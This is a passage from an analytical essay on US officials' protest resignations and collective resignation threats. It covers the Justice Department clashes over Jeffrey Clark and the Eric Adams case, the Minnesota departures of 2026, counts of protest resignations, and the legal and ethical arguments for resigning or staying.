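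The crowd broke into the Capitol at around 2 p.m. and interrupted the count. The department sent more than 500 agents and officers to help clear the building, and Donoghue went there himself. That evening he told Pence and the leaders of Congress that they could resume at 8 p.m. They did, and confirmed Biden's victory that night. If Trump had defied the officials' threat three days earlier and they had resigned, the department would have faced the attack without most of its leaders. Donoghue had considered this sort of risk when he asked Demers to stay.

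The officials had said nothing in public, so voters and members of Congress did not know on January 6 how close Trump had come to replacing Rosen. The New York Times revealed the plan later that month.

### Clark's account

Clark has since defended himself at length while declining to describe what happened. In May 2026 he answered written questions from two Democratic senators in *Combined Responses of Jeffrey Bossert Clark, Witness, to Questions for the Record*. He cited executive privilege and three related protections in refusing to say how often he had spoken to Trump, what they discussed or who else had seen the letter. He argued that only Trump could waive these privileges, and that Rosen, Donoghue and Pak had violated their duty of confidentiality by testifying. President Biden had authorized their testimony in 2021, but Clark maintains that a new president cannot simply waive his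 predecessor's privilege.

On the substance, he made three main points. The draft letter referred to "irregularities", not fraud, and irregularities do not require intent to deceive. He had asked to see the department's files on its election investigations but never got access. And he had helped defeat a lawsuit that sought to control how Pence handled the count, which in his view disproves the claim that he would do anything to keep Trump in office.

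The last point has some support, because Rosen also testified that the department had asked the court to dismiss that case. The other two do not justify the letter. It stated that the department had identified serious concerns, but the officials in charge of the investigations had told Clark that this was untrue. If Clark had not seen the files, he had even less basis for describing their contents to Georgia.

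### What happened afterwards

Rosen ran the department until Trump left office on January 20, 2021. Engel also left that month and had returned to private practice by the time he testified.

Federal agents searched Clark's home in June 2022. Special counsel Jack Smith's indictment of Trump initially included Clark as an unnamed, uncharged co-conspirator, but Smith dropped those references after the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that presidents have broad immunity for official acts. Prosecutors in Georgia did charge Clark, but that case has been dismissed. Trump has also pardoned him.

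After returning to office, Trump chose Clark to lead the White House office that reviews federal regulations (Bravender, 2025, *Jeff Clark's comeback tour*). Clark ran it in an acting role for most of the first year. He left in March 2026 and became vice president of litigation at the Oversight Project, a conservative watchdog group.

Jeffrey Clark's law license is still in dispute. On July 31, 2025, a majority of the disciplinary board in Washington recommended disbarment because he had "attempted to engage in flagrant dishonesty", according to Bloomberg Government's *Jeffrey Clark Faces Disbarment Over 2020 Election* (2025). Law & Crime reported that two members preferred a three-year suspension. The D.C. Court of Appeals will make the decision.

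The Justice Department, whose leaders had threatened to resign over Clark, now supports him. On May 13, 2026, it sued the disciplinary authorities, arguing that they were punishing him for official acts and that the president's immunity would mean little if the president's lawyers could be targeted over internal discussions. Attorneys general from 20 states objected that the suit would put federal lawyers beyond the reach of local discipline, according to Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*. The court had still not ruled on disbarment when the Washington Examiner published *Jeff Clark’s yearslong disbarment fight tests reach of DC Bar over Trump* after the department sued. A lawyer who receives an offer like Clark's will have to weigh years of costly proceedings against a pardon and a senior White House job.

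## Counts of protest resignations and the departures of 2025 and 2026

The three confrontations at the Justice Department are famous partly because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often American officials resign in protest and what usually follows. Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck collected less famous cases as well for the twentieth century up to the 1970s, as did the law professor Kathleen Clark for Donald Trump's first term and a watchdog group for his second. Each defined a protest differently, so their totals can't be compared to show a trend.

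### A survey of the twentieth century

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Weisband and Franck counted a resignation as a protest if the official publicly criticized the government between six months before leaving and two years after. The criticism had to be "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable". They then looked at who returned to government, and did the same for Britain. The figures below come from Robert Shapiro's *Book Review* (1976), which is otherwise highly critical of the book.

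| | US: protested | US: left quietly | Britain: protested | Britain: left quietly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of those who resigned | 8.7% | 91.3% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Later regained equal or higher office | 3% | 20% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Of the American protesters, 11.8% ever returned to government in any post, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. These percentages are probably based on very few people. The protesters' figures would fit a group of 34, of whom four returned to government, one of them to a post of equal rank, so two or three different careers would have changed the result substantially.

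Weisband and Franck blamed an American ethic of "team play" that penalizes protest. British ministers keep their seats in Parliament when they leave the cabinet, so they still have a political base and a place to speak. Weisband and Franck proposed a constitutional amendment under which members of Congress would fill the US cabinet while keeping their seats.

Shapiro doubted that the statistics could support these conclusions. An American who resigned in protest might have stayed out of government because the other party won the next election, or because he was too disillusioned to want to return. Even quiet resigners regained equal office about twice as often in Britain as in America, so some of the difference must come from how parliamentary government works. Shapiro also thought the definition misclassified some people. Thomas Jefferson left George Washington's cabinet quietly in 1793,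 but he had encouraged James Madison to answer the defenders of Washington's foreign policy in print, and he later led the opposition party to victory.

Those objections mostly concern the career penalty. The 8.7% figure is better supported, and it remains useful because none of the later counts compares protesters with everyone else who resigned.

### A catalogue of Trump's first term

Kathleen Clark used a much looser definition in *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (2021). She counted any resignation with some sign that the official disagreed with an action of the Trump administration or a statement by Trump. She started from published lists of departures, checked news coverage for reasons, and searched Google and Twitter for people who left after the attack on the Capitol.

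Clark's catalogue lists 55 full-time officials and 87 part-timers, most of whom sat on advisory boards or committees. The part-timers, well over half of the total, had no full-time government job to lose. Of the full-time officials, 27 were Trump's own appointees, 21 were civil servants and 7 were holdovers appointed by Barack Obama. Clark thought the total was much higher than under earlier presidents, but she knew of no lists from their terms to compare it with.

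Many of these people left together. After a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville turned violent in August 2017, Trump said there was blame on both sides. Members of his manufacturing council began resigning one at a time, until several decided a "united withdrawal" would have more effect. Twelve left in all, and the 17 members of a presidential arts committee resigned the same week. In January 2018, 10 of the 12 members of the National Park System Advisory Board quit because the Interior Department would not meet with them. After the attack on the Capitol, 23 Trump appointees, including two cabinet secretaries, resigned with at most two weeks left to serve.

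Trump could do without nearly all of these people. When six members of his HIV/AIDS council resigned in June 2017, he kept the others for six months and then fired them. In Clark's view, most of those who resigned wanted to distance themselves from Trump and did not expect to stop anything. The exceptions include the head of the US embassy in Beijing, who resigned rather than formally notify China that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement, but any other diplomat could deliver that message.

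Clark distinguishes these departures from threats to resign. She argues that a group resignation draws attention to a problem, while a group threat by enough high-profile officials can give them room to push back. Her two examples are the confrontations of 2004 and January 2021.

### Tallies of the second term

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group strongly critical of Trump, has published two counts for the period since January 2025. It compiled both from resignation letters, news reports and other public information.

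The narrower one, CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, covers the early months. It lists 72 officials from 13 agencies who resigned publicly after being asked to do something they considered illegal or contrary to their oath of office. Twenty-one of them worked for the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists that Trump had turned over to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation. In a joint letter, they wrote that they would not use their skills "to compromise core government systems".

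In 2026 CREW reached a much larger figure for the Justice Department alone, counting 608 officials who had resigned in protest or been fired for political reasons.

| How they left, as CREW classified it | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Resigned in protest at the administration's actions | 353 |
| Resigned after an order they believed illegal | 53 |
| Fired in political retribution | 116 |
| Fired for "ideological purity" | 79 |
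| Fired for refusing an order they believed illegal | 7 |

Only 60 of the 608 had received an order they thought was illegal. The other departures were tied more broadly to politics in the department. The Civil Rights Division accounts for 214 of the departures, and in December 2025 more than 200 of its former employees signed a letter saying they had left because the administration had turned the division's mission upside down. Such a letter makes it easy to classify its signers as protesters, though some may have had several reasons for leaving.

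CREW calls its totals an undercount, which is surely right, since they omit officials who left without explanation. It also had to make some debatable choices. It describes Melanie Krause, the acting head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), as resigning after she refused to hand over data on undocumented residents. According to The Bulwark's *It Takes Guts to Quit on Principle*, other officials cut her out of the talks, and she learned of the data-sharing agreement after the Treasury had given the details to Fox News. Denise Cheung, a senior prosecutor in Washington, refused to open a criminal investigation into environmental grants because she thought the evidence was too weak. Her boss then asked her to step down, and she did. CREW counts her among the protesters, but one could reasonably call her departure a firing.

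### The order to drop the Eric Adams case

The most fully documented resignations of the second term came in February 2025. The previous September, a grand jury had indicted Eric Adams, the Democratic mayor of New York, on five counts that included bribery, wire fraud and soliciting campaign contributions from foreigners. The US attorney's office for the Southern District of New York, which covers Manhattan, was due to try him in April.

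On February 10 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general and one of Trump's former defense lawyers, ordered the office to drop the charges. The trial judge, Dale Ho, set out the sequence of events in *United States of America v. Eric Adams* (2025). Bove wrote that he had not assessed the strength of the evidence. He argued that a former US attorney's publicity-seeking had tainted the case, and that the prosecution kept Adams from focusing fully on illegal immigration and violent crime. He wanted a dismissal "without prejudice", which would let the department refile the charges, and he said the next US attorney would review the matter after the mayoral election in November.

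The Trump administration had put Danielle Sassoon in charge of the office three weeks earlier. She had also clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia, so she was hard to portray as a Democratic partisan. In *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon*, Sassoon (2025) told Attorney General Pam Bondi on February 12 that she could not make either argument to a court in good faith. She wrote that Adams was seeking leniency because his office allowed him to help the administration, and that keeping the charges in reserve would implicitly threaten him with prosecution if his help proved unsatisfactory. She also alleged that Adams's lawyers had urged "what amounted to a quid pro quo" at a meeting on January 31, and that Bove had ordered the collection of the notes one of her colleagues took there. Adams's lawyers and Bove denied any such bargain.

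Sassoon's letter to Bondi was a threat to resign, although people usually call it a resignation letter. She asked for a meeting and wrote that she was "prepared to offer my resignation" if Bondi would neither meet her nor reconsider. She resigned about a day later. Bove (2025), in *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III*, replied on February 13 that he accepted the resignation she had emailed at about 1:50 that afternoon. He wrote that she had no discretion to interpret the Constitution in a way that conflicted with the policies of an elected president. He moved the case to Washington and put two of her prosecutors on leave while the department investigated them.

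### How Bove got a signature

Bove next turned to the Public Integrity Section, the department's specialists in corruption cases. More people resigned, a few at a time.

| Date in 2025 | Who resigned | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 13 | Danielle Sassoon | 1 |
| February 13 | Kevin Driscoll and John Keller, who supervised the Public Integrity Section | 3 |
| February 13 | Rob Heberle, Jenn Clarke and Marco Palmieri, of the same section | 6 |
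| February 14 | Hagan Scotten, a prosecutor on the Adams case | 7 |
| February 17 | Ryan Crosswell, a trial attorney | 8 |
| April 22 | Celia Cohen, Andrew Rohrbach and Derek Wikstrom, prosecutors on the Adams case | 11 |

Scannell, Perez and colleagues reconstructed those two days for CNN in *‘It was never going to be me’*. After Driscoll and Keller quit, their colleagues went to a nearby bar to toast them. Bove then asked to speak to three more of the section's lawyers, who went back to the office for a video call. They tried to talk him out of making them sign. When he insisted, they resigned immediately and returned to the bar.

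Scotten resigned the next morning, although nobody had asked him to file the motion. In *Resignation Letter from Assistant United States Attorney*, he described a tradition of resigning "in a last-ditch effort to head off a serious mistake", but he clearly did not expect to prevent this one. He wrote that Bove would eventually find someone who was "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to file the motion.

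That Friday, February 14, Bove met the section's remaining career lawyers. According to Reuters' *US prosecutor agrees to seek dismissal of Adams charges under pressure* (2025), he gave them an hour to decide among themselves who would file. CNN's sources said he did not explicitly threaten to fire anyone. Crosswell, who resigned the following Monday, wrote that Bove had made clear there would be "professional consequences" and had mentioned what happened to the prosecutors in New York.

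The lawyers then met without Bove and discussed resigning together. Most came to favor choosing one person to file the motion, which would end the standoff. Edward Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, volunteered to protect the others. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sullivan, Bove and Antoinette Bacon, a supervisor in the Criminal Division, signed the motion that evening. It described the seven departures up to that point as the department's biggest mass resignation in recent memory.

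This meeting came closer than anything else in the episode to the situation in models of collective threats. The lawyers were in one place, could talk freely, and could find out what the others would do before committing. But Bove had set the terms so that a single signature would release everybody. Each person who joins a conditional pledge makes the rest safer, whereas each lawyer who refused to sign put the rest at greater risk, and the one who signed could fairly see himself as doing his colleagues a kindness.

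The lawyers also had little leverage, because Bove had the authority to sign the motion himself and eventually did. By Crosswell's account, Bove wanted a career lawyer's name on it "to add legitimacy". Trump had also wanted to use the department's reputation in January 2021, but he had to persuade the public then, whereas in 2025 the department had to persuade only a judge, who had little power to deny the motion.

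Trump could have ended the prosecution without any lawyer's help by pardoning Adams. CNN reported that Adams's lawyers had asked the White House about a pardon and heard nothing back. A pardon would have given up the option of reviving the charges, the part of the order that Sassoon had found most threatening to the mayor's independence.

### The judge's ruling

A federal prosecutor who wants to drop an indictment needs the court's permission. Ho ruled on April 2, 2025, and rejected both of Bove's reasons. He found no evidence that the prosecutors had acted improperly, and he did not believe the case had kept Adams from helping with immigration enforcement. "Everything here smacks of a bargain," Ho wrote. On February 13, with the charges still pending, Adams had announced that he would let federal immigration officers operate at the Rikers Island jail.

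Ho still granted the dismissal. He reasoned that if a single prosecutor tries to drop a case for bad reasons, a judge can refuse and the department can assign someone else, but no court can make the department's leaders prosecute. He dismissed the case *with* prejudice, however, so that nobody could bring the same charges again. Otherwise, he reasoned, people would inevitably think that the mayor's freedom depended on how well he served the administration's immigration policy.

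Sassoon had wanted a trial, and the resignations failed to bring one about. Ho dismissed the charges permanently, so Adams could not be tried on them and the department lost its hold over him. The resignations may have done a little to make the dismissal permanent. Ho summarized Sassoon's letter at length, having received it through briefs from outside groups. Without it, he would have known less about the January meeting and her office's view of the evidence. But his main ground for ruling out new charges was the department's own explanation for dropping the case, which he would have had anyway.

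The department's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, said that prosecutors like those who had refused "have no place at DOJ". Three of those prosecutors, whom the department had placed on leave, resigned in April after learning that they would have to express regret to get their jobs back. "We will not confess wrongdoing when there was none," they wrote in a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Three more prosecutors resign in aftermath of dismissal of case* (2025). In a misconduct complaint against Bove in late February, Senator Whitehouse's office (2025) had counted eight resignations. The three in April brought the total to 11, according to Talking Points Memo's *Three Fed Prosecutors Resign Instead Of Bending The Knee*.

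### The Minnesota resignations of January 2026

In January 2026 an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent killed Renee Good in Minnesota. According to CREW, 13 prosecutors in the state's US attorney's office resigned because the administration refused to investigate the agent and had opened a criminal investigation into Good's widow. Five senior prosecutors in the Civil Rights Division resigned after its head, Harmeet Dhillon, indicated that the division would not investigate the agent either. A supervisor at the FBI's Minneapolis office also left after growing pressure to stop looking into the agent's conduct. Together, the 19 had more than 160 years of experience at the Justice Department.

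These prosecutors were in an even weaker position than the lawyers in the Adams case. Bove needed somebody to sign a motion, while in Minnesota the administration mostly wanted the department to do nothing, which required no signature. When prosecutors resign because their superiors have refused to open a case, the department loses the people most likely to press for it. But somebody had to carry out the investigation of the widow, and the loss of 13 colleagues presumably made that harder.

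The public bore much of the harm from these departures. Federal prosecutors in Minnesota dropped at least six criminal cases because their office was so short of staff. In one, the defendant had 12 earlier felony convictions and faced up to 25 years in prison for drug trafficking. The prosecutor handling that case had retired in the aftermath of Good's death, after 40 years with the department.

At the same time, the office had to answer a flood of petitions from immigrants challenging their detention. An ICE lawyer who had volunteered to help told a judge that "the system sucks" and that she would rather be held in contempt than carry on. The department ended her assignment.

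CBS News' *Federal prosecutor fired after investigating ICE officer for civil rights offenses* reported that the department fired a federal prosecutor in Minnesota who had stayed to investigate possible civil rights crimes by an ICE officer in connection with a shooting. Four people familiar with the matter confirmed it.

### The threats that no count includes

Weisband and Franck, Kathleen Clark and CREW all counted people who left, so their counts omit officials who stayed because their threats to resign succeeded. These cases therefore don't show that resigning, or threatening to, almost never works.

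| What follows a private threat | What appears in public |
| --- | --- |
| The president backs down | Nothing, unless someone talks later |
| The president goes ahead and the official stays | Nothing, and the official has good reason to keep quiet |
| The president goes ahead and the official leaves without explanation | An ordinary departure |
| The president goes ahead and the official leaves and explains why | A protest resignation |

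Suppose officials make 100 private threats to resign and 40 succeed. Of the 60 officials whose threats fail, say 20 stay, 25 leave quietly and 15 resign in public. Someone counting protest resignations would find 15, all following failed threats. Now suppose that only 5 of the 100 threats succeed, and that of the other 95 officials, 40 stay, 40 leave quietly and 15 resign in public. The count is again 15, though the success rate is 5% instead of 40%. Even an accurate count of protest resignations therefore cannot show how often private threats succeed.

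Histories and memoirs have the opposite bias from CREW's tallies and lead readers to overestimate how often threats to resign work. Officials whose threats worked have every reason to describe them, and much of what is known about 2004 and 2021 comes from the people who made the threats. Hardly anyone volunteers that they threatened to resign, lost the argument and stayed.

Counts of protest resignations can miss successful threats. George Shultz told reporters he might resign over lie detector tests, and his threat was effective enough for Harvard's Kennedy School to write a teaching case about it. But because he kept his job, he would not count as a protester under Weisband and Franck's rules.

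This was an easy case to win because the administration had only just announced the tests and could drop them with little harm to itself, while losing a secretary of state over them would have been very damaging. Shultz was also objecting to something the government would have done to him personally, which made his threat to resign believable. Because he had spoken publicly, backing down would have humiliated him.

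The same man was in a much weaker position over the sale of arms to Iran, because a threat to resign had little force when people already wanted him to go. According to Brown University's discussion, he later testified that people, including some of his friends, were calling on him to resign if he could not be loyal to Reagan.

### Why so many departures changed so little

In 2025 and 2026, Trump's appointees often seem to have seen nothing to gain from keeping the people who objected. When Crosswell resigned, Bove said in a statement that templates for resignation letters were widely available online. When the government's top vaccine regulator quit over Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s views on vaccines, a spokesperson said he had "no place" at the agency if he did not support Kennedy's plans. In the dozen or so such cases The Bulwark collected from the first months of the term, the administration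 never tried to persuade anyone to stay.

Some of this was bravado, since administrations don't like to admit that a resignation has hurt them. But the administration's conduct suggests that it largely meant what it said. By CREW's count, it fired about 200 Justice Department officials. Senior officials had also been considering whether to abolish the Public Integrity Section, according to Scannell and colleagues. If all the section's lawyers had resigned on February 14, they would have partly accomplished this themselves, which may be one reason they decided not to.

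The administration could also usually find someone else to carry out the disputed act. Elizabeth Oyer, the department's pardon attorney, refused to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's gun rights, which he had lost over a domestic violence conviction. The department fired her, though it denied that Gibson was the reason, and later added him to the list of people whose rights would be restored. The IRS had four commissioners within three months. Two of them left over access to taxpayers' data, but the agency agreed to share the data anyway. In cases like these, an official who objects can delay the act by a few days or weeks, which matters little at the start of a four-year term but would have mattered more in January 2021, when Trump had three days.

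The order in which people left also worked against them, though probably less than either of these things did. The 11 resignations reached Bove a few at a time, so he could respond to each group before the next came. He placed prosecutors in the first group on leave as an example, and by the time he met the remaining lawyers on February 14, they knew the consequences of refusing. In 2021, by contrast, Trump heard about all the likely departures at once, while he could still change his mind. Sassoon mentioned only her own resignation in her letter to Bondi. By Bove's account, she had told him that her team would not file the motion either, but he had no reason to think that supervisors in Washington would resign too.

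A united threat probably would not have saved the Adams prosecution, because Bove was willing to sign the motion to dismiss it. It might have made dropping the case more politically damaging, since eleven simultaneous resignations, led by Trump's own choice for U.S. attorney in Manhattan, would have been a bigger story than resignations spread from February to April. But the seven that came within two days were already national news, and the department still filed its motion on the evening of the second day.

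The departures have had one effect that the administration evidently did not want. By 2026 CREW was reporting that judges had sanctioned, fined and even held some government attorneys in contempt because their understaffed offices could not keep up with immigration cases. A government that loses enough lawyers cannot do everything it wants in court, whether or not it regrets losing them. This check is slow, because offices run short of lawyers months after the order that people resigned over. It is also indiscriminate, because it harms detainees who need someone on the government's side to read their files and notice that they should go free.

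## Legal and ethical arguments over resigning

A threat to resign may be wrong even if it would work. Critics object that the officials who make such threats are unelected, unlike the president. In an older debate, people who agree that an order is bad disagree over whether an official does more good by resigning or by staying.

### The case from Article II and elections

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive power" in a president. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 decision on the Federal Trade Commission, took this to mean that all the power delegated to the executive branch belongs to the president. Chief Justice John Roberts connected this to elections, writing that if the president can remove his subordinates, they remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted by Ballotpedia).

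The objection to resignation threats is that they weaken accountability to voters, who can punish a president or his party for a bad decision but cannot punish an assistant attorney general. If a dozen such officials can stop a decision by threatening to leave together, they have a veto that neither the Constitution nor any voter gave them. They may sincerely believe that the order is unlawful, but the president's lawyers often disagree, and courts exist to settle such disputes. Emil Bove made a similar argument when he told Danielle Sassoon that she could not set her reading of the Constitution against an elected president's policies.

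The three dissenters in *Slaughter* rejected the majority's account of the history. They pointed out that the Constitution has no general provision on removing officials, that the delegates who wrote it did not debate the matter, and that later judges and commentators disagreed about it. But the case was about whether Congress may protect officials from dismissal, so someone who sides with the dissenters can still think officials should not band together against a president.

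### What a resigner gives up

Defenders reply that resigning obstructs a president less than most other forms of dissent. An official who resigns gives up the powers of the office instead of using them against the president, as one who leaks information or stalls orders does, and the president can then appoint someone who agrees with him. Article II may let him choose and dismiss his assistants, but it does not entitle him to any particular person's signature. An official who explains the resignation also gives voters information they need to hold the president to account.

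This defense suits Elliot Richardson in 1973. He resigned, Robert Bork signed the order, and the public could read Richardson's reasons the same day. It is less convincing for a mass resignation threat, which is meant to leave the president with nobody to carry out the order, so its organizers can hardly claim to be leaving him free to act. A successful threat does not inform the public either, because nobody resigns and gives their reasons. The threats of 2004 and January 2021 were both private, which probably helped them work but makes them hard to defend as a service to voters.

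Each official may resign alone, and the president has no better claim to ten people's work than to one person's. A defender could cite both points, but they don't prove that officials may resign together, because the law sometimes forbids people to do together what each may do separately. For example, rival companies can each raise their prices, but they may not agree to do so.

Whether a threat to resign can be defended therefore depends partly on what it is about. January 2021 is the easiest case to defend, because Donald Trump wanted the Justice Department's help in overturning an election, and respect for elections cannot justify that. In 2004 the officials objected to a president who claimed in secret that he could override an Act of Congress, so they were siding with one elected branch against another. Neither justification would apply to officials who threatened to resign over a lawful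 policy they merely disliked.

Threats made to protect an agency's own interests are a harder test of the general defense of resignation. Officials who resign to save their budget also give up power, leave the president free to act and inform the public, so the defense covers them just as well. Yvonne Chiu, a professor at the US Naval War College, mentions the nearest historical example, the 1949 "Revolt of the Admirals", in The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice*. Naval officers fought the cancellation of a new aircraft carrier and the role planned for the new Air Force. The civilian secretary of the Navy resigned in protest. None of the officers resigned, though one captain retired early.

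If the admirals had threatened to resign together, they would probably have said, and believed, that the country's safety was at stake. A useful test is whether officials can name a law or a promise that the order would break. Richardson could name a promise to the Senate, and James Comey and his colleagues could name a statute. The admirals would have had mainly an opinion about strategy that favored the Navy.

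### What *Trump v. United States* changed

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court decided when prosecutors can charge a former president for what he did in office. The case arose from Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election, including his dealings with the Justice Department.

| Kind of act | Immunity from prosecution | What the Court said about Trump's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
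| Use of powers that belong to the president alone | Absolute | Covers his discussions with Justice Department officials and his threats to replace the acting attorney general |
| Other official acts | At least presumptive; prosecutors must show that a charge poses no "dangers of intrusion" on the executive branch | Covers his pressure on Vice President Mike Pence, unless prosecutors could overcome the presumption |
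| Unofficial acts | None | Left the trial court to decide whether his dealings with state officials and private allies belonged here |

In Trump v. United States, the Supreme Court treated Trump's conduct in the standoff of January 3, 2021 as absolutely immune from prosecution. The majority reasoned that only the executive branch decides which crimes to investigate, and that the president must be able to discuss those decisions with the Justice Department and dismiss the attorney general. Prosecutors had alleged that the investigations Trump wanted were shams, but the Court held that this did not affect his authority, and that judges may not examine a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official. It also barred prosecutors from using advisers' testimony about immune conduct at trial. Jeffrey Rosen and Richard Donoghue could still tell Congress what Trump said to them,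 but presumably could not tell a jury at his trial.

The ruling removes a warning that officials could have attached to a threat to resign, though they can still resign or threaten to. In 2021 a government lawyer could tell Trump that using the department in this way might lead to his prosecution after he left office. That warning would now be wrong. Officials can still warn a president about impeachment, a hostile judge or public disgrace. The president's immunity is less clear for an order like Bush's in 2004, because Congress had passed a law on surveillance and the Court gave only presumptive immunity where the president shares authority with Congress.

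The ruling may also affect how easily a president can find a willing replacement for an official who resigns. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel during the 2004 surveillance dispute, is among the scholars who think subordinates can still face prosecution. If so, a president who wants something illegal done has to find people willing to risk prison for it.

Morrison (2025), in *All the President's Men*, calls this view untenable. He distinguishes remedial immunity, which protects someone from a particular penalty even if the conduct was illegal, from substantive immunity, which means the conduct is lawful because Congress had no authority to forbid it. Remedial immunity is why nobody can sue a president for damages over his official acts, though people can sometimes sue the aides who carried them out. In Morrison's reading, the Court gave the president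 substantive immunity when it described his control of investigations as exclusive. Subordinates who carry out his orders are using his power, so they would share his immunity. A prosecutor who opened a sham investigation on the president's orders would then be safe from criminal charges, lawsuits and injunctions.

Morrison doubts that the justices meant to go this far, and he suggests limits, such as the constitutional rights of the person under investigation. When he wrote in August 2025, the administration had relied on the ruling in other disputes but had not yet used it to protect subordinates. If the ruling does protect them, a replacement has one less reason to refuse an order to investigate or prosecute someone. Even if it doesn't, the president can pardon people for federal crimes, as Trump pardoned Jeffrey Clark. Professional discipline would remain a deterrent, but the Justice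 Department is now suing to limit that too.

### Staying to soften a bad policy

After Trump won in 2016, many writers advised officials on whether to stay, and Kathleen Clark surveyed their advice. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, argued that responsible people had a duty to serve because there was reason to fear how Trump would govern. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, told young conservatives to join the administration but keep a signed, undated letter of resignation in their desks. He withdrew the advice five days later, after dealing with Trump's team. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of Lawfare, thought career officials should stay until someone asked them to do something improper and then resign as loudly as the law allowed. In his view, resigning over a specific illegal order would have far more effect than leaving in anticipation of one.

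Several of these writers told officials to decide in advance what they would refuse to do. Those who stayed could build alliances, put their objections in writing or go to an inspector general. Clark's best example of doing this well is the intelligence official who reported Trump's phone call with a foreign leader in 2019. He first told a CIA lawyer, then learned that a White House lawyer who had helped hide the record of the call was also looking into the complaint. He went to a congressional staffer and filed a formal complaint, which led to Trump's first impeachment. Clark also describes a Justice Department lawyer who tried to resist from within and later concluded that she had been enabling harm.

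Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, gives the fullest account of the choice between resigning and staying. Luban, a law professor and philosopher, uses the term "desk mitigators" for officials who stay to make a bad policy less bad. The term echoes a German word, translated as "desk perpetrators", for officials who set crimes in motion by signing papers. The same person can be both, since softening an evil policy usually means helping to carry it out. Officials who stay may also gradually stop noticing what is wrong, and colleagues who see a respectable person at work every day may conclude that nothing is wrong.

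The philosopher Hannah Arendt, writing about Nazi Germany, believed that these risks were decisive. She argued that obedience in politics is support, so decent people should resign. Luban tests her view on two lawyers who stayed. Bernhard Lösener, the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews, helped draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 and fought to exempt people of mixed ancestry from them. Helmuth James von Moltke advised military intelligence on international law and argued against war crimes, sometimes when everyone else in the meeting disagreed. The regime executed him in January 1945. Luban compares the two men using four factors from the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin.

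| Factor | Lösener | Moltke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How bad the main wrong was | Persecution of German Jews | War crimes by the German military |
| Whether he took part knowingly and freely | Yes | Yes |
| What he contributed to it | He wrote persecutory laws and also narrowed them | Nothing; his work was to prevent it |
| Whether he shared its purpose | Partly; he joined the Nazi Party out of conviction and would have accepted second-class status for Jews | No |

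Lösener claimed to have saved more than 100,000 people, according to Roiphe's review on Jotwell, where law professors discuss new scholarship. Luban doubts such large estimates because Lösener counted people who were exempt on paper, many of whom were not safe in practice. Lösener also assumed that a fanatic would replace him, although his superior was partly on his side and might have chosen someone similar. He says little about what else he did during his ten years in the job. The same questions apply to other officials who justify staying by the harm they prevent.

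Luban nevertheless concludes that Arendt was wrong to rule out staying, since both men did some good and neither lost his moral judgment. But he thinks officials should stay only if they keep resisting and have allies and some room to maneuver. He also warns of what James Thomson, who left the US government over Vietnam, called the "effectiveness trap", in which officials keep quiet about one issue so that people will listen to them on the next, and may never find an issue worth the risk.

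Nazi Germany is an extreme example, and Luban does not equate it with Trump's government. Roiphe argues in Jotwell that the answer should depend partly on how evil the regime is, so Arendt's advice may have been right for Germany but too severe for other governments. But she adds that officials may excuse themselves more easily when less is at stake. *A Practitioner's Perspective on Complicity and Lesser Evils*, by a career Justice Department lawyer who served during the first two years of Trump's first term, confirms that Luban accurately described the choice she and her colleagues faced.

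*Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, another response, criticizes Luban's framework as "overly individualist". Luban agrees that officials may have reason to quit if others would follow, but he found no sign that anyone would have followed Lösener or Moltke. He does not explore what a group could do by threatening to leave together, which is an important gap for the subject of mass threats. The allies a desk mitigator needs could also join such a threat, so an official may have to stay for a while to find them. Donoghue spent weeks rebutting Trump's claims of election fraud before he could tell him that the department's other leaders would leave too.

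### Who remains after the objectors leave

In January 2026, after prosecutors in Minnesota resigned over the Renee Good case, the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* that "every principled resignation is an adverse selection." Economists use "adverse selection" for situations in which the wrong people systematically join or leave a group. When officials resign on principle, the people most willing to refuse an unlawful order leave the office, and the others stay.

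Suppose 12 of an office's 20 lawyers would refuse such an order. If nine of them resign over the first order and their superiors hire compliant replacements, only three are left to refuse the second. Cameron and de Figueiredo's model reached a similar result in a different way.

The main reply is that resigning also sends a signal. People can complain without giving anything up, but someone who gives up a career over an order evidently thinks it matters. A public resignation can also create what economists call common knowledge. Officials who each privately think an order is wrong may not realize that their colleagues agree. Once someone openly resigns over it, they all know that the others have seen the objection too.

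Tabarrok accepts both points and gives the example of Richardson, whose resignation was "like lighting the beacon". He doubts that anyone would respond to such a signal today. In 1973 the opposition party controlled Congress, and its members began working on impeachment within days. The resignations over the Eric Adams case made national news, but the administration still ended the prosecution.

Tabarrok thinks officials should generally stay for now and use their voice, for example by demanding orders in writing, asking for an inspector general's review and building coalitions that will outlast the political appointees. He admits that staying corrupts people through a series of small compromises. He therefore suggests officials ask whether they are being told to do wrong or only to refrain from doing right, what exactly they could block by staying, whether things might change soon, and whether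 they will keep to limits they set now.

His advice depends on those channels still working. Trump tried to fire the head of the whistleblower office, and the Minnesota prosecutor who stayed to investigate an ICE officer was dismissed, which suggests that the channels do not work well. An official who expects to be fired for objecting may lose little by resigning first.

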